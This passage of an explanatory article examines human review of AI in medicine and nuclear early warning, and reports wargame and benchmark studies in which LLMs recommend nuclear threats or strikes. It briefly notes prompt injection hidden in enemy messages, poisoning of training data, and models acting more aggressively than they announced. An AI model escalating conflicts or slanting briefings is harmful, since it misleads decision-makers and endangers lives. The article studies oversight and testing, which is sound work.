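A bolder option is to let **the AI read alone below a risk threshold**, so that radiologists see only the more suspicious images. In an invented example, 100,000 women attend screening, 800 have cancer, and the AI clears the 50,000 lowest-risk images, 16 of which show cancer. Radiologists would have missed some of the 16 anyway, and they can spend the time saved on difficult images, so this may be worthwhile. But if a faulty update raised the 16 to 160, no radiologist would see any of those images. If radiologists read a random tenth of the cleared images and spotted every cancer in them, they would normally find one or two, but about 16 after the faulty update. This check requires 5,000 readings, but nothing else in this arrangement would reveal the fault quickly.

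Finally, **the AI can act without prior review**. This is the goal of Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's decisions. In the second phase, the company is to check 10% of cases. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies, but there appear to be no published results yet for prescriptions that no doctor reviewed first.

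In the first phase, when a doctor wanted more information about a renewal the AI had recommended, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. But Fierce Healthcare describes no second look at renewals the first doctor had approved, so the extra step could only raise the rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the AI didn't ask, the doctor might not have known either. The state has begun an independent review, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would give reviewers an independent source of information.

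The threshold for moving to the next phase is also low. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. Later spot checks catch errors only after the patient has the drug. The pilot excludes injections, painkillers and ADHD drugs and covers only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. These limits probably protect patients more than the review does. Utah's medical licensing board called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension, but the state kept it running and set up a joint working group with the board.

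### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including AI that reads scans or marks growths during a colonoscopy. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software doesn't count as a device. It must be for health professionals, not analyse images or similar signals, and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach with guidance saying it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The exemption depends on doctors being able to check the advice, but in Qazi's trial many errors got through even though the doctors could check it.

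Manufacturers can get FDA approval for future updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan needs one. This is quicker than reviewing every update and stricter than letting manufacturers decide alone, although a hospital still has to find out when an update has arrived.

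After approval, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This works better for a broken pump than for software that misses slightly more cancers than it did last year, because no single missed cancer looks like a malfunction. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies plan to monitor how their AI performs in use, but there appears to be no general duty to measure its accuracy again at each hospital.

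Utah's pilot is largely outside this system. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about human review. It classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Most diagnostic software falls into this category. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act explicitly requires these people to remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee the system, and must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

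None of these duties applies yet. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses the Act lists individually, such as software that ranks emergency calls or patients by urgency. The 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. In a separate revision of the device rules, the European Commission has also proposed that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, so the 2028 date may change for them. For now, Europe's existing medical-device rules apply.

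### The case against compulsory review

As critics say, making a doctor approve everything can delay care and make decisions worse. In Utah, when a doctor asked for more information about a recommended prescription renewal, the second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary. If every such request held up a prescription, many patients would wait needlessly. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to an LLM. Access didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, while the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

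The cases in that trial were written summaries, which suit an LLM better than real patients do. But the objection doesn't depend on one trial. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A doctor who reviews all of them corrects 40% of the errors but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions. The review removes 20 errors and adds about 28, so the total number of errors rises.

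Now suppose the doctor reviews only the 100 most doubtful cases, and these contain 30 of the errors. The doctor corrects 12 and adds about two, which leaves 40 errors instead of 50. So the criticism is a good argument only against reviewing every case in the same way. Hospitals should also weigh errors by the harm they do, since an unnecessary blood test is usually less harmful than the wrong drug. Because an AI can be confident and wrong, doctors also need to see a random sample of the other 900 cases.

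Delay is easier to deal with. Utah's renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so for many drugs a doctor could check the decision in the first few days after the patient gets the tablets. A doctor should review the decision before treatment where one dose could do serious harm, or where the treatment is irreversible, as with surgery.

### Signs that review has become a formality

- **Overrides are close to zero.** If a blind sample shows that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers change 0.2% of its decisions, they are catching at most one error in 25. A very low rate is fine only if the sample shows that the AI is almost never wrong.
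- Reviewers approve difficult cases as quickly as easy ones, or faster than anyone could read them.
- They rarely open the original scan or laboratory result.
- They miss errors that the hospital has planted, especially findings the AI left out.
- A doctor has to justify disagreeing with the AI but can agree with one click.
- Nobody can say how well the same doctors do with the AI switched off.

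## Preventing false alarms in nuclear early warning

Unlike a doctor, who can order another test, an officer who doubts a missile warning can only consult the sensors that are already running. Any second source of evidence therefore has to be part of the warning system before the alarm sounds.

### How missile warning works

A long-range missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of its flight. Infrared satellites can usually detect the heat within about a minute, and software compares its brightness and movement with those of known missiles. The missile then coasts through space, where its heat is much harder to detect. Ground radars pick it up once it rises above their horizon and measure its position and speed, which indicate where it will land. The main American radars for this are in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Hays explains that these sites lie near the shortest routes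 over the Arctic.

Different things fool satellites and radar. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can look like a hot engine to a satellite but produces no radar echo, while the Moon produces an echo but has no exhaust flame for a satellite to detect. This is why the United States requires warning to come from independent kinds of sensor.

Radar can't provide this second check in every direction. The US closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south. Satellites might detect such an attack when no radar could confirm it.

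Waiting for the radar also uses up much of the available time. In a hypothetical attack, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A satellite detects it at minute 1, a radar detects it at minute 10, and officers finish their assessment at minute 13. If the order to retaliate has to go out by minute 22 to launch the country's own missiles before the warheads land, the president has nine minutes to decide.

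The deadline matters only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. Hays describes the alternatives of waiting for the first nuclear explosions or for the end of the attack. A false alarm is far less dangerous under either option, because no explosions would follow. The US deliberately doesn't reveal which it would choose.

### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive missile attack after detecting the rising Moon. The radar's designers hadn't allowed for echoes from so far away, and the computer treated them as coming from much nearer. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that receives these warnings, doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

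On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the apparent attack showed up at four command centres at once, which seemed to rule out a local glitch, but all four relied on NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. Bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. A press report from the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), however, says officials were sceptical and saw no need to notify the country's leaders.

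On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber and missile command showed a growing number of incoming missiles. NORAD constantly sent test messages that looked like real warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero, and a faulty chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The missile counts on the screens made little sense, and the sensors showed no attack. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that it happened again three days later. Some bomber crews started their engines during this second alarm. The congressional audit office, GAO, later blamed lax test procedures and a 46-cent chip, and the repairs cost over $16 million.

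The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts the well-known story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president when he learned that the warning was false. A general's notes from the time cast doubt on the story, and Brzezinski may have mixed up two of the alarms.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile engines. Petrov said years later that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and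 colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a warning against relying on immature or poorly tested systems. Oko had been in full service for only about a year, and the Thule radar had been in service for only days when it gave a false alarm of its own. The same concern applies to AI systems that receive regular updates, because each update in a sense makes the system new.

In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked properly, but the computers that combined their data and passed on the results were faulty. AI that merges sensor data would do the same job as those computers. In 1960 and 1983, people judged the alarms using information that wasn't in the warning systems, such as where Khrushchev was or how a war would probably start. But such information can also make a false alarm more believable. For example, Petrov's alarm came three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations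 with the US were very bad.

### What AI would add, and who uses it

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. For example, if a satellite detects a hot spot, a fusion program might calculate where a missile launched from there would be ten minutes later and look for a weak radar echo at that point. Anomaly detection learns what a sensor normally records and flags anything unusual. Hays reports that engineers are exploring AI to separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to distinguish missile paths in cluttered data.

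The United States already uses some AI for early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and research groups. It describes rule-based AI that merges data from several command centres, which is consistent with the systems Mishra and Reiner describe. The US is probably exploring machine learning too, but whether it is considering LLMs isn't clear. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. A fault shared by two AI-processed sensors therefore seems to be mainly a future danger for the US, and the US still has time to design against it.

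The US is also adding many new warning satellites that have not gone through the strict certification required of the existing ones. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to this lower-quality data. Software may have to do this weighting, because no officer could compare so many sensors by hand in a few minutes.

There appears to be no reliable public account of machine learning in Russian or Chinese missile warning. Hays expects both countries to add increasingly sophisticated AI to their nuclear command systems. Su and colleagues quote a Chinese scholar, Lu Chuanying, who worries that opaque AI in nuclear control could make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. His comment shows that Chinese experts are discussing the problem, but it doesn't show what China has installed. The secrecy is itself a risk, because the workshop's participants feared that states would assume the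 worst and believe a rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles.

### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Machine learning works best with thousands of examples of what the program has to recognise. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and wartime strikes, so a program can learn what a launch looks like. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no real examples to teach a program how an attack differs from other events. Su and colleagues add that there have also been too few nuclear crises to train AI on.

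Engineers can simulate attacks instead, but the simulation contains their guesses about the enemy's missiles, decoys and timing. A program may learn these guesses, or accidental features of the simulation, and then miss a real attack that looks different. Training on simulated data could also have made the 1979 alarm worse, because a program trained on exercises would probably have classified the exercise data as an attack immediately and with great confidence.

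Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of attacks, but unusual events are often harmless. The first moonrise over the Thule radar would have been highly unusual compared with the few days before it. A detector can learn from a false alarm like this only after it has happened.

Rarity also makes the software hard to test. To be 95% confident that it raises false alarms on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could replay old recordings much faster, but the first modern American warning satellites date from 1970, so even a complete archive would cover only about 20,000 days. Much of it would also come from sensors that have since been replaced.

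An adversary may also try to fool the system. A state planning an attack would want the software to classify its missiles as something harmless. It might cause repeated false alarms so that officers stop trusting the warnings. A third party might want to make one nuclear state believe another was attacking. The fictional crisis in Hays's study begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison the data used to train AI. If one AI model processes both satellite and radar data, an attacker may need to fool only that model.

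### What a second alarm is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and each sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks. The first sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. When it raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore 99 in 10,099, or about 1%.

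A second, independent sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks. It would repeat only about one of the 10,000 false alarms, so an attack reported by both sensors would have about a 99% chance of being real. If both sensors used the same AI, and a shared fault made the second repeat half of the first one's false alarms, there would be 5,000 false double alarms, and an attack reported by both would have only about a 2% chance of being real.

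| Alarms in 100 million days | Real | False | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Second sensor repeats 1% of false alarms | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Second sensor repeats half of them | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |
| AI cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, but the second repeats half | 98 | 500 | 16% |

Even a 1% overlap reduces near certainty to about even odds. The last row is perhaps the most relevant to AI. A model that cut false alarms tenfold would look very successful in tests of either sensor alone, but false double alarms would be 500 times as common as with two ordinary, independent sensors. The people in the conference would be unlikely to know about the shared fault. They would see two kinds of sensor agreeing and might be 99% sure that the attack was real.

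The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody knows. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from one sensor would mean a 91% chance that an attack was under way, even though the sensor was no more reliable. A false alarm is therefore most convincing in a crisis, when leaders are also most likely to act on it. Software that displays a single probability has to rely on someone's guess about the enemy's intentions.

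Requiring two alarms also raises the number of missed attacks, in this example from one in 100 to two in 100. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to adopt AI more widely and quickly. A state with few missiles, which might lose most of them in a first strike, has particular reason to worry about misses.

### The case for AI in early warning

Better AI could plausibly prevent some false alarms. A program that tracks the positions of the Sun and Moon can discount signals that line up with them, which might have prevented the alarms of 1960 and 1983. It also doesn't tire during a night shift, and it might detect that every missile on the screen exactly matches last month's exercise. If each sensor's false alarms fell tenfold and the sensors remained independent, the probability that a single alarm signalled a real attack would rise from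 1% to 9%, and false alarms from two sensors at once would almost disappear.

AI might also allow more time for decisions. Hays argues that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more people. In the invented timeline, cutting the officers' assessment from three minutes to one would give the president 11 minutes instead of nine. But AI can't make the radar detect the missile sooner, because the missile must first rise above the horizon. New satellites can track missiles for longer, but they also rely on infrared, so they can't replace the radar as a different kind of evidence.

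Leaders may not use the extra minutes to think. Some workshop participants feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions. Hays cites the USS Vincennes as an example of what can happen when automation leaves too little time for deliberation. The American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's own system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

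The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, including changes in doctrine and simpler upgrades. A state willing to wait for the first explosions before retaliating would gain more time than any software could provide. But it would need weapons and communications that could survive the attack, which is much harder for states without submarines that can stay hidden at sea.

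### Conditions for using it safely

The satellite and radar data should go through separate programs, written by different teams and trained on different data. Each program should produce its own assessment before other software combines the results. Engineers can test this by giving both programs the same disturbances, such as a wrong clock or leftover exercise data, and counting how often both raise an alarm. They would need thousands of trials, because even a 1% overlap did great damage in the example.

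Separate programs will sometimes disagree. In 1985 the GAO listed as a problem that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. That complaint is fair when two centres see different attacks in data from the same sensor, but using identical software for every sensor would bring back the shared fault. It would be better for every centre to see the same results, each labelled with the sensor and program that produced it.

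Officers also need to see the original sensor data, in a copy that the AI can't alter. In 1980, checking this data showed officers that the missiles on their screens weren't real. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes mapping each sequence of failures that could turn an AI's invented threat into a nuclear launch, and estimating the chance that every safeguard fails. One of the paper's safeguards is an operator who checks the source data. This works as a separate safeguard only if the same AI hasn't already filtered the data and operators have practised reading it under time pressure. The crew of the Vincennes had the right data but misread it under that kind of pressure.

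Finally, the AI should indicate how uncertain it is. After the false alarms of 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that nobody would take irreversible action on "ambiguous computer information", according to a memo quoted by Time. This assurance offers little protection if the software makes ambiguous information look clear. The display should show how often similar signals have been false, whether the AI's training data included such signals, and which kinds of sensor have confirmed the attack. If ten satellites report missiles coming from the south and no radar covers that direction, the display should show that there is no independent confirmation.

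## Testing AI advice for nuclear crises

After officers assess a missile warning, somebody has to tell the president what is happening and what the choices are. An LLM could do much of this work and could influence the decision without making it. Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will control nuclear use, but those people could still be reading briefings written by an LLM.

Suppose an intelligence report says that a rival's mobile missile launchers have left their base, probably for an exercise held every autumn. A summary that mentions the launchers but leaves out the exercise contains no false statement, yet it will alarm the president more than the full report would. The LLM can also influence the president by ranking options, because a president with nine minutes may seriously consider only the first two or three out of ten. A nuclear threat will look much safer if the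 LLM predicts that the enemy will back down. Some intelligence consists of messages the enemy wrote, and the enemy could hide instructions to the LLM in them (prompt injection).

There appears to be no public evidence that any state uses an LLM for nuclear advice. But Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that most parts of the American military use Anthropic's Claude every day, alongside the Pentagon's Maven system. Ordinary staff work could therefore bring LLM-written text into a nuclear crisis, even if nobody decided to use AI for nuclear advice.

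### Twenty-one games between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had LLMs play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, including three in which a model played against a copy of itself. The crises included a race for minerals and a plot to overthrow the government. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

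In 95% of the games, both sides at least hinted at using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model went further, as a share of its 14 games (a game against a copy of itself counts as two).

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

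The first column may slightly overstate actual use of nuclear weapons because it also counts threats to destroy cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

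Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and a single accident turned each choice into all-out war, with attacks on cities.

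Some press reports gave a more alarming impression. Computer Weekly wrote that the models had "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of the scenarios, which readers could easily take to mean nuclear war. It also gave GPT-5.2's tactical strike rate as 79%, which is Gemini's figure. The 95% figure is confusing partly because the paper uses it both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side reached the tactical level. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, uses it in the second sense. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports more clearly that at least one model used a tactical weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and that strategic strikes happened three times. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*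 puts tactical use at about 75% of games, and it is unclear why.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

The scoring probably explains some of the models' aggression. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a larger gap between the two actions meant a larger gain. Under these rules, a side that made a concession tended to lose territory. The game counted an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn, so a model could win by launching alone. In a real war, the victim might well still have submarines to retaliate with. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and two of the three all-out attacks happened there.

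GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games limited to 12 to 20 turns, it always reached that level and won 75% of the time. Only some of the crisis scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result still matters for nuclear advice because a president facing a missile attack has only minutes to decide, and a model that seemed cautious in a test without a deadline might give quite different advice under that pressure.

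The models' predictions may be even more relevant, because a real adviser would make forecasts too. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponent's aggression, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Depending on the model, 6–11% of predictions were at least 200 points too low, on a scale where all-out conventional war is 100, the first tactical nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. In two games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted that it would hold back again, just before GPT-5.2 launched the attack that ended the game. The opponent was always another LLM, however, so the games don't indicate how well these models would predict a human leader's actions.

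Claude mostly did what it had announced when the actions were mild, but in the middle of the scale it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time. The game allowed bluffing, so this isn't evidence that Claude would mislead the officials it advises.

### Eight models and 151 scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short questions instead of games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis or a war, and the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other 75 scenarios concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the deciding role and added sentences to the text, which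 produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight LLMs five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together with nuclear use they made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of responses. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country is a poor guide to how a model will answer.

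The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. On 24% of the prompts, or 42% for DeepSeek, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. But a president would normally see only one answer and wouldn't know that asking again might have produced different advice.

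A model can answer consistently without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times on 72% of the prompts, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Restraint in a crisis also didn't carry over to other nuclear questions. Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control 69% of the time.

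On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias. The differences could still mislead American officials who used an LLM to guess what North Korea would do next, although the benchmark didn't test predictions.

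Added pressure had a smaller effect. When the researchers inserted sentences saying the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The fixed options also left out answers the models would otherwise have given. When the follow-up test offered "None of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control. Those 14 all proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A real adviser would often say something similar, so multiple choice may make the models look cruder than they are.

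### Why the two studies give such different numbers

Payne's percentages are of whole games, whereas those of Jensen and colleagues are of single answers. Games lasted 16 turns on average, so each model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with an independent 5% chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in 56% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.95^16).

Payne's tables allow a rough estimate of the rate per choice. They list 28 choices at the tactical level or above before the final turn of a game, and the final turns could add at most 42. With about 650 choices in total, the rate is between 4% and 11%. This is well above the 2% rate of nuclear use in the multiple-choice test, but far closer to it than 64–86% is.

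A game also lets a conflict build up, because each side's escalation gives the other a reason to escalate, whereas the crisis in a single question stays as the expert wrote it. The outcome of a game therefore depends heavily on the opponent. In the same scenario about a wavering alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns, but two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

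Neither study estimates how often an LLM would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. Payne's games resemble a real crisis in that they unfold over several moves. The design of Jensen and colleagues is closer to the role of an adviser, who makes recommendations that a leader can reject. No person in either study read the advice and then decided what to do.

Both studies also lack a human baseline. A model's 8% rate of recommending a nuclear threat would look restrained if experienced officials did so in 15% of the same scenarios, but alarming if they did so in 1%.

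Max Lamparth and others made this kind of comparison in 2024, using a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the result showed that LLMs can be more aggressive than national-security experts and that their choices change when the scenario does. But the game had no nuclear options, and the models are now very old.

### What a change of language can do

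*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in four languages. Each model advises Alpha, a nuclear-armed country competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. After nine rounds, Alpha has armed its weapons. In the final round, Alpha can launch and win immediately, and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt describes this as an academic game, states that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

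In the version where Alpha is already far ahead and has no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13%. When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 93% to 17%, but when Alpha was losing, Claude Sonnet still launched in 90% of the Japanese runs. Switching from English to Japanese had no clear effect on five of the nine models, most of which launched nearly every time in any language.

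Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha far ahead, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Claude launched less often in Japanese because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons deals more with their victims, which is plausible but hard to test without the training data.

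Using Japanese is not a dependable safeguard, and using other languages can raise the launch rate. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run. When the two countries were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but launched in 30% of Portuguese runs. Simply telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. An ally that translated an American system's prompts could get quite different advice from the same model.

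GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which shows how much the results depend on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game of up to 12–20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One final move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

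The rows are not strictly comparable, because Payne's figures count games and include some threats. Even so, someone who saw only one of these tests could have judged the same model very restrained or extremely dangerous, depending on which one they saw.

### Making a model less aggressive

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and others had LLMs run invented countries in a wargame. As Jensen and colleagues describe it, most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons in the game. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. This was one of the first studies to raise the problem of LLMs escalating conflicts, and it led others to ask whether users could prevent this.

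In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter made two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame and found that the models escalated much less. They argue that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are therefore premature, especially since the US government already uses them.

Their result is a good reason not to treat aggression as a fixed property of a model. It is a weaker reason to rely on such changes, because somebody can forget them, an update can weaken them, and the tests in Japanese and English suggest that adding one sentence to the prompt can have a large effect in the opposite direction. Advice that escalates less is also not necessarily better. A president needs an adviser who notices when the other side is about to attack, even if the advice is to hold back, and GPT-5.2, the most restrained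 model in Payne's open-ended games, kept underestimating its opponents.

### How people respond to the advice

Bad advice does no harm if its recipients reject it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how likely people are to do so in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

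People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among the people who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence, and whether the aid was described as highly tested. A short course on AI might therefore move military officers from distrust to excessive trust. The medical experiments on automation bias also suggest caution, because doctors who had taken a course on AI still accepted many planted errors.

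The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Generals and presidential advisers have far more experience, which may make them less likely to follow bad advice, although experienced radiologists also followed wrong suggestions. Identifying an aircraft is also much simpler than judging a rival's intentions. There seems to be no public experiment in which senior officials receive an LLM's advice during a simulated nuclear crisis.

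### A procedure for testing an advisory system

**Testers should repeat every question many times.** If a model recommends a nuclear threat 10% of the time in a particular crisis, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it (0.9^5), while 30 runs have a 4% chance. Testers should shuffle the options each time and report how often the model gives each answer, including refusals. Setting the model to give the same answer every time would only hide the problem, because a small change in wording could still produce different advice.

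Testers should vary the country, the wording and the deadline, and write down beforehand which changes ought to alter the advice. Replacing India with Pakistan may reasonably alter it, since the two have different nuclear policies. Changing "the enemy has moved its launchers" to "launchers have been moved by the enemy" should make no difference. The tests also need versions in each language the staff use, and versions in which the leader has ten minutes to decide instead of a week.

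Testers should compare the model's answers with those of officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts who answer the same questions without seeing the model's advice. These experts will disagree with each other, so the comparison should be between the spread of their answers and the spread of the model's. Past crises could supply cases with a known outcome, but the famous ones are probably in an LLM's training data, so testers would have to disguise them or use cases that are still secret.

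**Tests should cover the configured system**, meaning the model with the instructions, documents and tools it will have in use. OpenAI found that the additions it uses for ChatGPT could greatly reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems, so tests of a bare model can make the configured system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system independently. If the system will summarise intelligence, testers can add doubts to the reports, such as "probably an exercise", and count how many appear in the summary.

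The tests should also include the people who use the configured system. In a simulated crisis, the testers can give some teams sound advice from the LLM, some teams advice with a planted error, and some no AI, with the same time limit for every team. The difference between the first two groups indicates how far teams follow a mistake. Comparison with the teams without AI shows whether the system helps, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to accept its risks. The testers would have to repeat the procedure after each update to the model, its instructions or its documents.

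## Whether an AI could bring about a launch without authority

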